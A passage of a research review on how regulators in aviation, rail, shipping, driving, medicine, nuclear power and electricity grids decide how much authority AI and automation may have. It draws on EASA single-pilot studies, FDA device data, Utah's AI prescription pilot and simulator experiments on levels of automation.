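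Progress has been slower than EASA once expected. *Collaboration with automation* (Drogoul and Palanque, 2024) reproduces the timetable from EASA's 2020 roadmap, which put the first usable Level 3 guidance in 2024 and, based on manufacturers' plans, single-pilot airliners in 2030 and autonomous ones in 2035. Drogoul and Palanque think the caution is justified, and cite an image-recognition program that looks for debris on runways. It found 1,566 objects and missed 215, or about one in eight. The program dates from 2023, so its error rate is weak evidence about current systems, but a new system would still have to demonstrate a much lower one.

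The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) classifies AI by whether it changes in use, rather than by how much authority it has. "Learned" AI stops changing before it enters service, so a regulator can test it once and expect the same behaviour later. "Learning" AI continues to change in use and needs continual checking. The FAA plans to begin with lower-risk uses and warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with people. US airline rules require at least two pilots, however capable the automation is.

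### Flying an airliner with one pilot at the controls

EU rules require two pilots on commercial flights in all jets and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. After manufacturers approached EASA about changing this, the agency commissioned a study of two ideas. Both would depend on automation replacing enough of the second pilot's work for one pilot to fly alone. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Rouwhorst and Ferraiuolo, 2025) defines the first, "extended minimum-crew operations", as flights with two pilots on board, one of whom rests during the cruise while the other flies. In the second, "single-pilot operations", only one pilot is on board and flies from take-off to landing.

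Most of the work concerned extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs). Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, compared these with normal two-pilot flying, in which a pilot may take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes in their seat, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. An eMCO would leave one pilot alone for 120 to 150 minutes.

The researchers listed about 25 situations that crews must handle, from routine radio calls to engine failure, and worked out what would change in each if one pilot were resting. They drew on earlier research, industry interviews, a large survey of pilots, and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. They assumed that the autopilot would stay on and that the lone pilot would wake the other if anything complicated happened.

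**Incapacitation.** A pilot who becomes ill or falls asleep may be unable to call for help. Sudden medical incapacitation is very rare. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a companion report on flights with no second pilot, cites a rate of 0.45 cases per 10 million flight hours. Subtle incapacitation seems far more common. Pilots in the survey noticed it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. But the survey didn't define the term, and the answers probably include severe tiredness, so this is not a medical rate.

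A second pilot is good at noticing when the other is incapacitated. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, second pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect it, and a minute and a half on average. The researchers found no device that could match this. Eye trackers may fail with sunglasses or in poor light, and pilots are unlikely to accept sensors that measure brain activity. A system that monitors for unusual control inputs will detect little during the cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for long periods. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they might arrive too late, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

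The companion report also cites US accident data from the 1980s. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases of incapacitation and 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. Scheduled airline flights had 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft each time. These data are strong evidence for having a second pilot on board, but weaker evidence against letting that pilot sleep during the cruise. They also come from aircraft with much less automation than today's.

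In the A320 experiment, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone. Several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. The lone pilots reported boredom throughout, and their workload was comfortable or lower. Bainbridge's point about vigilance seems to apply, although these are the pilots' own reports and few crews took part.

People think less clearly just after waking, and earlier research suggests that this effect, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. The plan was for the woken pilot to stay out of decisions until it passed. In the simulator, most participants found that rule hard to follow, particularly if the woken pilot was the captain. They also struggled to work together again as a crew, though the researchers hadn't given them a procedure for the handover briefing.

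After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask within that time, and Rutten and colleagues could not say whether this was feasible.

Two pilots routinely check each other's settings and decisions, and a lone pilot loses those checks. During a simulated medical emergency in the cabin, a lone pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. Software could check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no technology or procedure that would replace the second pilot's checks in general.

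The lone pilot's need to use the toilet was another obstacle. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between toilet visits, about as long as the planned period alone, and the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in. If the need became urgent, the resting pilot might have to take over while still half asleep.

### What "cannot be demonstrated" means

Rutten and colleagues concluded that a level of safety equivalent to two-pilot flying "can currently not be demonstrated". Under the test they applied, anyone who wants to remove a protection must show that something else protects equally well. They did not estimate an accident rate for the arrangement or conclude that it was dangerous, and a concept can be less safe than two-pilot flying while still being very safe in absolute terms.

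Part of the problem was that the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their systems for monitoring the lone pilot or briefing the returning one, so nobody could estimate how well those systems would work. Some simulator results were mildly favourable. For example, crews dealt with an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest period as they did without one. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment did not test the most important case, in which the emergency itself wakes the pilot.

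The researchers looked for other ways to handle cross-checks and subtle incapacitation, and found none as good as a second pilot. This is evidence that the arrangement would have removed a protection, given the equipment available in 2025. It is not known how many accidents that protection prevents during the cruise. Manufacturers could overturn the conclusion by showing that new equipment performs these tasks as well as a second pilot, which could be measured for at least some of them.

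It is also unclear how much airlines would gain. The aim was to use fewer pilots on long flights, but Rutten and colleagues expected new costs for equipment and training. They expected no savings unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they found no sign that regulators planned to do so.

The obstacles are greater for flights with only one pilot on board. There would be no second pilot to wake, and if the only pilot failed to respond near the ground, the aircraft could crash almost at once. EASA would have to change the rule that requires two pilots, and a manufacturer would have to show that one person could manage every phase of flight. According to the companion report, small aircraft are allowed to fly with one pilot partly because fewer people would die in a crash. A large airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers, so the same chance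 of failure per flight would lead to far more deaths.

### What manufacturers, unions and aviation workers want

Manufacturers argue that cockpits already have enough automation for one pilot to handle long stretches of the cruise. According to Rutten and colleagues, manufacturers also say that better systems, with new procedures and training, could be a step towards more autonomous flying and perhaps single-pilot airliners. The study's consultation group included Airbus, Dassault and Embraer, as well as the two main pilots' bodies, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA).

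In a joint position paper summarised by IFALPA (2025), pilots' organisations accept that AI can improve decisions and safety oversight, but say that it must support pilots and never replace them, and that people must keep full control and accountability in all operations. Taken literally, this position permits EASA's Levels 1 and 2A and excludes Level 3. It probably also excludes Level 2B, because the user has only partial authority at that level.

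Smaller crews would help sell an aircraft and would threaten pilots' jobs, so both sides have money at stake. Their arguments may still be right, but neither side's position is evidence about accident rates. According to Rouwhorst and Ferraiuolo, the subject was sensitive enough that the study team, after discussions with EASA, avoided social media and public conferences.

Other aviation workers seem less firmly opposed to AI. In 2024 and 2025, EASA surveyed aviation professionals across Europe about eight hypothetical uses of AI. Average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint. About two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one use, but they may have accepted the others. Respondents' main concerns were the limits of AI's performance, privacy, accountability and safety, and a strong majority wanted robust regulation.

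Respondents also worried that people would lose knowledge and skills if AI took over all or part of their tasks. The survey did not measure anyone's skills, but their prediction comes from people who know the work and agrees with what Bainbridge expected of conventional automation.

### Trains, ships and cars

The scales for other kinds of transport also have a point where a person may stop watching continuously.

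| Scale | Continuous watching ends at | What people still do at that step |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's AI levels | Level 3A | Respond to alerts |
| Grades of train automation | Grade 3 | Operate the doors and deal with emergencies on board |
| Degrees of ship autonomy | Degree 4 | Hold legal responsibility as master |
| Levels of driving automation | Level 3 | Take over when the system asks |

Railways have gone furthest in removing the driver. At automation grade 1, a driver controls the train, and protective equipment can stop it if the driver passes a stop signal or goes too fast. At grade 2, the train runs and stops automatically, but a driver in the cab watches the track and deals with problems. London's Victoria line has worked in roughly this way since 1968. Grade 3 removes the driver from the cab but keeps an attendant on board, as on London's Docklands Light Railway. Grade 4 needs no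 staff on the train, as on the Copenhagen Metro and several Paris lines.

These driverless railways mostly rely on conventional automation and a controlled environment. Fences, tunnels and platform doors keep people off the track, and control-room staff supervise the whole line. The railways show that full automation can work in regular public service, but they are weak evidence that machine learning would work on open roads or in shared airspace. Automating a main line with level crossings is much harder, because the train would need to recognise obstacles that a driver now looks out for.

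For shipping, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body that sets rules for ships, used four degrees of autonomy when it reviewed its existing treaties. At degree 1, the ship automates some tasks and the crew remains ready to take control. At degrees 2 and 3, people control the ship remotely, with a crew on board at degree 2 and none at degree 3. At degree 4, the ship's own system makes the decisions. The duty to keep watch moves from the bridge to the shore as autonomy increases, and at degree 4 no one has it. A ship may change degree during a voyage.

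In 2025, the IMO planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026 and to bring a mandatory one into force in January 2032. Its committees had already agreed that every such ship must have a human master, who need not be on board. The master would therefore be responsible for a fully autonomous (degree 4) ship without necessarily watching it. The lookout rule in the international collision regulations is harder to adapt because it requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". Regulators will have to decide whether cameras and microphones satisfy this rule when no person is monitoring them.

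SAE International, an engineering standards body, classifies driving automation in road vehicles on a scale from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At level 3, the driver may look away while the car is within its operating limits, but must take over on request. In 2021, German authorities approved a level 3 Mercedes-Benz system for slow motorway traffic. At level 4, the car must reach a safe state by itself if something goes wrong, so nobody inside has to be ready to drive. Driverless taxis in several US cities work at this level within set areas. Level 5 would have no limits on where or when the car could drive.

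In road transport, a driver can stop watching the road at level 3 but must remain available to take over until level 4. A level 3 driver may be reading when the car signals the driver to take over, and then has seconds to understand the traffic. A resting airline pilot would have a similar problem, made worse by sleep. Level 4 avoids the handover, but only if the car can reliably detect a problem and stop somewhere safe. An airliner in mid-ocean cannot pull over, which is one reason why an arrangement that works for a taxi cannot simply be transferred to a cockpit.

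## Roles allowed to AI in medicine and energy

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises each medical device for an "intended use", which states what the device is for, which patients it suits and who may operate it. Some intended uses may require a doctor to confirm every output, while others allow software to give a result that no doctor has checked. Medical regulators have no single scale of autonomy like EASA's, so anyone who wants to know how much authority AI has in American medicine must read these documents device by device.

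### What approved devices may decide

Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's public list of AI devices up to June 2026. The agency authorised 18 in 2016 and 335 in 2025. Radiology accounts for 76 per cent of the entries. The list counts new versions of a product separately, and about a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging machines with AI built in. The list does not show which decisions each device is allowed to make.

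*Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025) classified 104 AI devices that the FDA approved between May 2021 and April 2023. For 52 per cent of them, the user had to confirm or approve the output. Another 27 per cent supplied information that clinicians could use directly, such as a measurement of how well the heart pumps, and 21 per cent supplied a decision. In an earlier sample of 49 devices approved up to February 2020, 29 per cent supplied a decision, so there is no sign that devices were given more authority over time. But the FDA has granted 60 per cent of its AI device authorisations since the start of 2023, and these samples include almost none of those.

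Devices that "supplied a decision" are usually less independent than the phrase suggests. In the earlier sample, most of them only prioritized scans, for example by flagging a suspected stroke so that a radiologist would read the scan sooner, and a doctor still made the diagnosis.

The FDA relies on clinicians to catch a device's mistakes, but manufacturers seldom test whether they do. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* examined the summary documents for 717 radiology devices authorised up to June 2024. Only 8 per cent of the devices were tested with a human in the loop, and 5 per cent were tested prospectively, which means on new cases instead of stored ones. Manufacturers rarely need such evidence, because 96 per cent of authorisations use the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already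 on the market. A later paper by Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Restricting a device to advice therefore determines who is responsible, but the decision is usually made without measuring how well doctors and the device work together.

### Surgical robots

Surgical robots have even less independence. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, screened 37,981 records and found 49 robots that the FDA had cleared between 2015 and 2023. They rated each on a five-level scale:

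- Forty-two were at level 1, where the surgeon controls the robot continuously.
- Four were at level 2, where the robot can carry out preprogrammed actions for a particular task. One removes prostate tissue with a water jet after the surgeon has completed a treatment map.
- Three were at level 3, where the robot also generates a plan for the individual patient. One mills bone for joint surgery, one guides prostate biopsies and one harvests hair follicles for transplants.
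- None reached level 4 or 5.

At levels 2 and 3, the surgeon reviews the plan and decides what the robot should do. The bone-milling robot then cuts by itself while the surgeon watches, so the surgeon is in the loop for the plan and on the loop for the cutting.

The FDA documents mention machine learning for only two of the 49 robots, where it helped with tasks such as controlling the camera and taking measurements. Neither robot was at level 3, so the most independent robots seem to rely mainly on conventional automation, although the maker of the hair-transplant robot advertises it as using AI.

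The ratings depend on who assigns them. *Surgery 4.0* uses a different scale and puts both robotic bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye before the lasers cut in a programmed sequence. Lee and colleagues caution that autonomy does not fully measure risk, which also depends on the procedure. A hair-transplant robot at level 3 can do much less harm than a level 1 robot operating near a major artery.

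### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina long before a person notices loss of sight, so patients need regular checks, but many miss them. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina taken in an ordinary doctor's surgery. *Developing medical devices with emerging technologies* describes it as the first FDA-authorised system to make a diagnostic decision without a physician's interpretation.

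The ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, ran the trial that supported the authorisation. It enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and 819 had results that could be analysed. Specialists at a separate reading centre graded more detailed images to establish who had the disease. The system flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy (87 per cent) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (90 per cent). Of the 581 people it cleared, 25 (about 4 per cent) needed a referral. That share would be lower in a clinic where the disease was less common.

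The intended use is narrow. AdvaMed (2025), a US association of device manufacturers, says one autonomous eye-screening system is for adults already diagnosed with diabetes. IDx-DR's authorisation also excludes people who have symptoms such as blurred vision or floaters, are pregnant, or have had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. These people need a specialist from the start. Other patients are referred to an eye specialist if the result is positive and screened again in 12 months if it is negative. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, staff retake them or refer the patient.

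*Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* puts IDx-DR at the highest level of automation, but argues that the risk of an autonomous system also depends on who monitors and responds to medical problems, whether there is a back-up, and where people use it. By those standards IDx-DR is fairly cautious, because it screens for one disease that usually develops over years, and a specialist examines everyone it flags before treatment begins.

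### Chest X-rays and skin lesions in Europe

In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays by itself when it finds no abnormality. It leaves any X-ray with a possible abnormality or a low-confidence result to a radiologist. When a hospital adopts ChestLink, the software first analyses old X-rays, then works on new ones while radiologists check its reports, and only then reports alone. ChestLink resembles the gate-keeper designs in breast screening, but "normal" is a broader claim for a chest X-ray than for a mammogram, because a chest X-ray can show many different diseases.

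DERM, an AI system from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions. In 2025 NICE, the body that advises the health service in England on new treatments, recommended it for adults whose doctors have referred them urgently with suspected skin cancer. The recommendation lasts three years while hospitals collect more evidence, particularly on black and brown skin. Lesions that DERM classifies as suspicious go to a dermatologist, as do those that staff cannot photograph properly, such as lesions under a nail or covered by hair. A patient whose lesion DERM classifies as harmless may leave the urgent pathway without seeing a dermatologist, although some hospitals have had a dermatologist check those results too.

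A mistake by DERM may be harder to correct than one by IDx-DR. Melanoma can spread within months. A discharged patient has no routine screening a year later that might catch a missed melanoma, so the patient has to notice a change and come back.

### AI prescriptions in Utah

Renewing a prescription is less tightly defined than reading a photograph, because the right answer depends on a patient's other illnesses, medicines and symptoms. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the first state-approved programme in the United States in which an AI system can legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The company Doctronic runs the system, a chatbot, under a 12-month agreement.

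The programme is open to people in Utah who have a chronic condition and whose medicine a licensed professional has already prescribed. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, about 190 medicines are eligible, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and thyroid disease. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* lists the exclusions: controlled substances, pain medicines, stimulants for attention-deficit disorders, and anything injected, which rules out ordinary insulin. The AI also may not issue new prescriptions or change a treatment plan, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

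ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how Doctronic's chatbot handles prescription renewals. The patient confirms their identity and answers questions about their medicines and medical history. The chatbot checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers the patient to a doctor who works for Doctronic's own telehealth service.

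Doctors review the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug. The AI may then approve renewals in that class on its own, subject to later audits of a sample. In July 2026 doctors were still reviewing every order, though the company expected to move to full automation soon. Even if doctors found no serious errors among 250 renewals, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent. That rate may be tolerable for a thyroid tablet but not for a drug with dangerous interactions. It would also help to know how often doctors renew prescriptions they should have stopped, since busy practices can approve renewal requests with little thought.

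In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting to the agreement, which they had learned of only after the state signed it. ABC News reports that they wanted the programme halted because medicines can have side effects and interact with one another. A five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a 2024 law lets it waive rules temporarily to test AI under controlled conditions.

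Utah has since tightened the process for new applicants. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that outside evaluators will vet new proposals and that the state must approve a company's safety benchmarks before anyone signs an agreement.

Utah has also widened the range of medical tasks it allows AI to perform. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports three new pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. All three could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). The acne pilot, run by the company Nolla Health, has three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Issuing a first prescription gives the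 AI much more authority than renewing one a clinician has already chosen, because the AI has to judge what the patient has and whether the drug is suitable. This is true even if acne is a fairly low-risk place to start.

It is unclear whether the FDA should have reviewed Doctronic's system. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Doctronic treats its AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, rather than as a medical device. This would avoid a slow and unfamiliar federal review. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, the technology behind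 most modern chatbots.

### Decisions that laws reserve for people

In August 2025, the US state of Illinois banned AI from providing therapy. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork such as notes and scheduling, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions by itself. AI may draft a treatment plan only if a therapist reviews and approves it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

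Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified health professional must make that decision after considering the patient's circumstances. Arizona's similar requirement for denials took effect in July 2026.

The California law lets insurers approve care automatically but requires a doctor to sign denials. That makes sense if the main danger is a patient going without needed treatment. A wrong denial can leave someone seriously ill, with an appeal as the only remedy, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money and occasionally exposes a patient to needless treatment. The required signature may still protect patients less than lawmakers hope, because a doctor who reviews hundreds of recommended denials a day can sign them without reading much.

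Neither kind of law contains a performance test. Illinois would forbid an AI therapist even if it achieved better results than most human therapists. Lawmakers may have good reasons for this, since therapy has no agreed measure of error and suicidal clients can come to harm quickly. But the ban reflects their judgement about an uncertain risk and is not evidence of how large that risk is.

### Nuclear plants

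In its 2023 strategic plan for AI, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out a tentative scale for nuclear work.

| Level | Who decides | Could the AI affect safety, security or control of the plant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, insight | A person, assisted by AI | No |
| 2, collaboration | A person, who checks and carries out the AI's recommendations | Yes |
| 3, operation | The AI, supervised by a person | Yes |
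| 4, fully autonomous | The AI, with no human intervention | Yes |

The NRC's scale combines an AI system's authority with the possible consequences of a mistake, which EASA assesses separately. A program that only advises operators how to adjust a reactor is still at level 2, because bad advice could affect the plant. In a joint 2024 paper, regulators in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States similarly considered both how much autonomy an AI system has and how serious its failure would be.

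Operating nuclear plants use AI mostly for tasks that do not involve the controls. At Diablo Canyon in California, staff use a generative AI tool to search the plant's technical documents. Other US plants use machine learning to sort workers' problem reports and to detect early signs of wear in equipment. These uses are close to level 1, but the boundary is not perfectly sharp, because giving a report about a failing valve too low a priority could eventually affect safety.

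Control-room staff keep their authority partly because US law requires it. Only licensed operators may handle a reactor's controls, and one must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. Nobody may operate other equipment that could change the reactor's power without that operator's knowledge and consent. The NRC grants these licences to individual people after training and examination. It wrote the rules long before modern machine learning, so they don't reflect an assessment of how well AI would do the job.

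There are also technical reasons for caution about using AI to run a nuclear reactor. Conventional automation already shuts the reactor down if pressure, temperature or power crosses a set limit, so operators deal with slower and less predictable problems, such as working out why several instruments disagree. Serious accidents are so rare that an AI developer would have very few real examples to train or test a system on. Simulators can supply some of the missing examples, but only for failures their designers have thought of.

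### Electricity grids

Grid operators, who deal with congestion every day, also keep the final decision. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) studied power grids, railways and air traffic together with companies that run them, including the grid operators RTE and TenneT. It found that grid engineers rely heavily on simulations and have few automated assistants. When a line is at risk of overload, an engineer thinks of a remedy, such as switching connections, changing which power stations run or drawing on batteries, and then tests it in a simulator.

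Mussi and colleagues describe a proposed AI assistant that would recommend remedies and learn from the operator's responses, but the operator would still choose. Each choice has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If a line can carry an overload for 20 minutes and a power station needs 15 minutes to change its output, the operator has five minutes to decide. After the deadline, conventional protection equipment disconnects the line, and its load shifts to other lines, which may then overload too.

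An AI assistant could help grid operators because it can compare far more combinations than a person can in five minutes, but the short deadline also makes its advice hard to check. Mussi and colleagues warn that an operator who trusts the AI too much might fail to act manually on a congested line and allow a widespread blackout. They want operators to be able to explore alternatives with the system, since operators given only an explanation would still have to trust it.

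They assessed the proposed systems in advance with a checklist for trustworthy AI, and concluded that a human in the loop is essential and that final decisions must remain under human supervision. They did not compare outages with and without human approval. In the same article, they also acknowledge that nobody has settled how far adequate human oversight is feasible. *Toward a holistic framework for human-AI collaboration in safety-critical systems* (Bessa, Leyli-Abadi and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats operators as central to decisions in all three kinds of network.

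The railway and air traffic companies were considering giving AI more authority than the grid companies were. Railway operators are exploring systems that detect a disruption, reschedule the trains and carry out the new schedule, while supervisors review performance and adjust the priorities. In air traffic, one proposal would have AI help divide the sky into sectors, each with its own controllers. Human supervisors make all those decisions today. The AI could recommend a division, put one into effect with a supervisor's consent, or act alone and let the supervisor revise the result afterwards.

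A bad train schedule mostly causes delays, because separate signalling equipment keeps trains apart. Grid operators have no equally harmless failure, because equipment that disconnects one line to protect it can overload the next. This probably explains much of the difference between the roles allowed to AI in rail scheduling and in grid operation.

### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

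The most relevant high-risk systems are AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale, as most diagnostic software does, and AI safety components in essential services such as electricity, gas, water and road traffic. An AI that helps prevent dangerous overloads could count as a safety component, but one that only forecasts electricity prices probably would not.

Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the EU AI Act's human oversight requirement does not prohibit fully automated operation. Article 14 requires people to approve individual results only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, where two people must normally confirm a match. An AI system that clears mammograms without a human reader could therefore comply if trained staff can monitor it, reverse its results and switch it off.

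Makers also have more time to prepare than the Act originally gave them. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start date for systems in listed uses, such as electricity supply, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the start date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

### Why some tasks qualify for full AI participation

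No regulator in either industry has published a simple test for when AI may decide alone. The cases so far suggest four conditions that help.

| Task | Is the question narrow? | Is the error rate known? | How long is there to correct a mistake? | What can the system do when unsure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye screening | Yes | Yes, from a trial before approval | Usually months | Refer the patient |
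| Prescription renewal | Partly | Only from checks during the pilot | Days to months, depending on the drug | Pass the patient to a doctor |
| Relieving grid congestion | No | No | Often minutes | Ask the operator, if time allows |
| Handling a reactor emergency | No | No, because real cases are too rare | Seconds to hours | Shut down, but cooling must continue |

More tasks meet these conditions in medicine than in energy because each patient is a separate case. A developer can test a program on hundreds of cases, and one wrong result usually harms only one person. A power grid is a single connected system, so one bad action can affect millions of people. Most of the data about a grid comes from ordinary days, which do not resemble its worst ones. Some industrial control carries less risk, and companies already let AI run the cooling of some data centres.

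The conditions do not explain every permission. Doctronic's chatbot reached patients because Utah had a law that allowed waivers. The same software, with the same error rate, would be illegal in a state without such a law. Surgeons approve every plan for a bone-milling robot, which keeps responsibility with a licensed person whether or not the approval catches many mistakes. Licensing nuclear operators also keeps responsibility with a person.

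Regulators and hospitals may also be more willing to let AI act alone if its developer accepts liability. The company behind IDx-DR has said that it accepts responsibility for the system's diagnostic errors, so family doctors who use the system do not have to answer for them. This gives the company a financial reason to keep errors rare and gives injured patients someone to sue. The trial of 819 patients is still better evidence of safety, because accepting liability does not itself make the readings more accurate.

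## Simulator experiments on how much to automate

Regulators rarely have a direct comparison of two ways to divide work between people and automation before they approve one. Researchers can compare them in a simulator by giving people the same job with different amounts of automation and then making the automation fail. Most such experiments have used conventional automation, usually with students as the operators.

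Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, asked 30 people to do a computer task in which they had to deal with targets moving across a radar-like display before the targets collided or ran out of time. The task had four parts: watching the display, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Endsley and Kaber assigned each part to the person, the computer or both, which produced ten levels from manual control to full automation. Occasionally the automation failed, and the person had to do everything by hand.

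During normal operation, people benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but this made it harder to recover when the automation failed. When the person and the computer generated options together, they did worse than either did alone. Letting the computer choose reduced the operator's workload and improved situation awareness, but barely improved performance.

In this experiment, which part was automated mattered more than how much was automated. The level of automation had almost no relation to how well people performed after a failure.

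*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with partial and full automation in a simulated flight task. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified a target, but the person flying decided whether to release the weapon. People responded faster to a separate monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. This is a reason, apart from accountability, to leave the last decision to a person.

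### The lumberjack effect

Researchers who study automation often describe a trade-off called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves results while it works, but leaves people in a worse position when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend this idea on the basis of a meta-analysis that three of them had helped to write in 2014. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

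The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the four stages of a task, did later stages, or had a higher level of automation within a stage. For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, between the degree of automation and each outcome. A tau of +1 means the outcome rose with every step up in automation, −1 means it fell with every step, and 0 means there was no consistent relation.

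| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages match the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but only the improvement in performance during normal running is strong and consistent. Performance after a breakdown got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments that measured it. Situation awareness fell in five of 11 experiments, did not change in four and rose in two, including Endsley and Kaber's. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

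The correlations also do not show how large the harm was. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers recorded only whether each difference was statistically significant and counted the rest as ties. An operator who took two extra seconds to recover and one who lost control completely could therefore produce the same score.

The simulated robotic arm experiment in *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations* had the largest loss of situation awareness, but also the largest gains in routine performance and the largest drop in workload, so the features that made the automation useful may also have reduced operators' awareness.

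### When the machine chooses the action

The 2014 meta-analysis suggested that the harm grows sharply when automation moves from analysing information to choosing an action. A grid operator who sees a forecast of an overloaded line has to think through possible remedies, and so comes to understand the network better, but one who receives a recommended remedy can approve it without doing that thinking. Psychologists have long known that people remember material better if they produced it themselves, and the same may be true of decisions.

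Six of the 18 experiments compared automation on both sides of this boundary. The average correlation was +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The second figure is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and two of the meta-analysis's authors had worked on both. The researchers also looked for the boundary after they had seen the main results. Their explanation is plausible but needs testing in new experiments designed for that purpose.

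If the meta-analysis is right, requiring human approval does less to keep people ready than it appears to. A system that recommends one option has already chosen an action, even if it waits for a person to agree. The meta-analysis recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they may have to take over. It found no "medium" amount of automation that gave the benefits without the drawbacks.

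Studies of nuclear procedures give some support to both parts of the trade-off. The nuclear engineer Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based versions of emergency procedures. With the most automated version, operators performed well and had less mental work, but their situation awareness was lower. In another experiment, 27 people used one of three computerised procedures in a simplified nuclear simulator. Some of the benefits appeared with procedures that displayed plant readings but had no built-in controls, which suggests better information can help even when people operate the equipment themselves.

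### A test with licensed nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, argue that the 2014 meta-analysis provides little evidence about skilled work. The participants were students in 14 of its 18 experiments. In the other four, they were air traffic controllers, airline pilots and two groups of military personnel, at least one of which was doing unfamiliar work. Three of these experiments measured situation awareness, and none found a significant effect. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no significant effect either.

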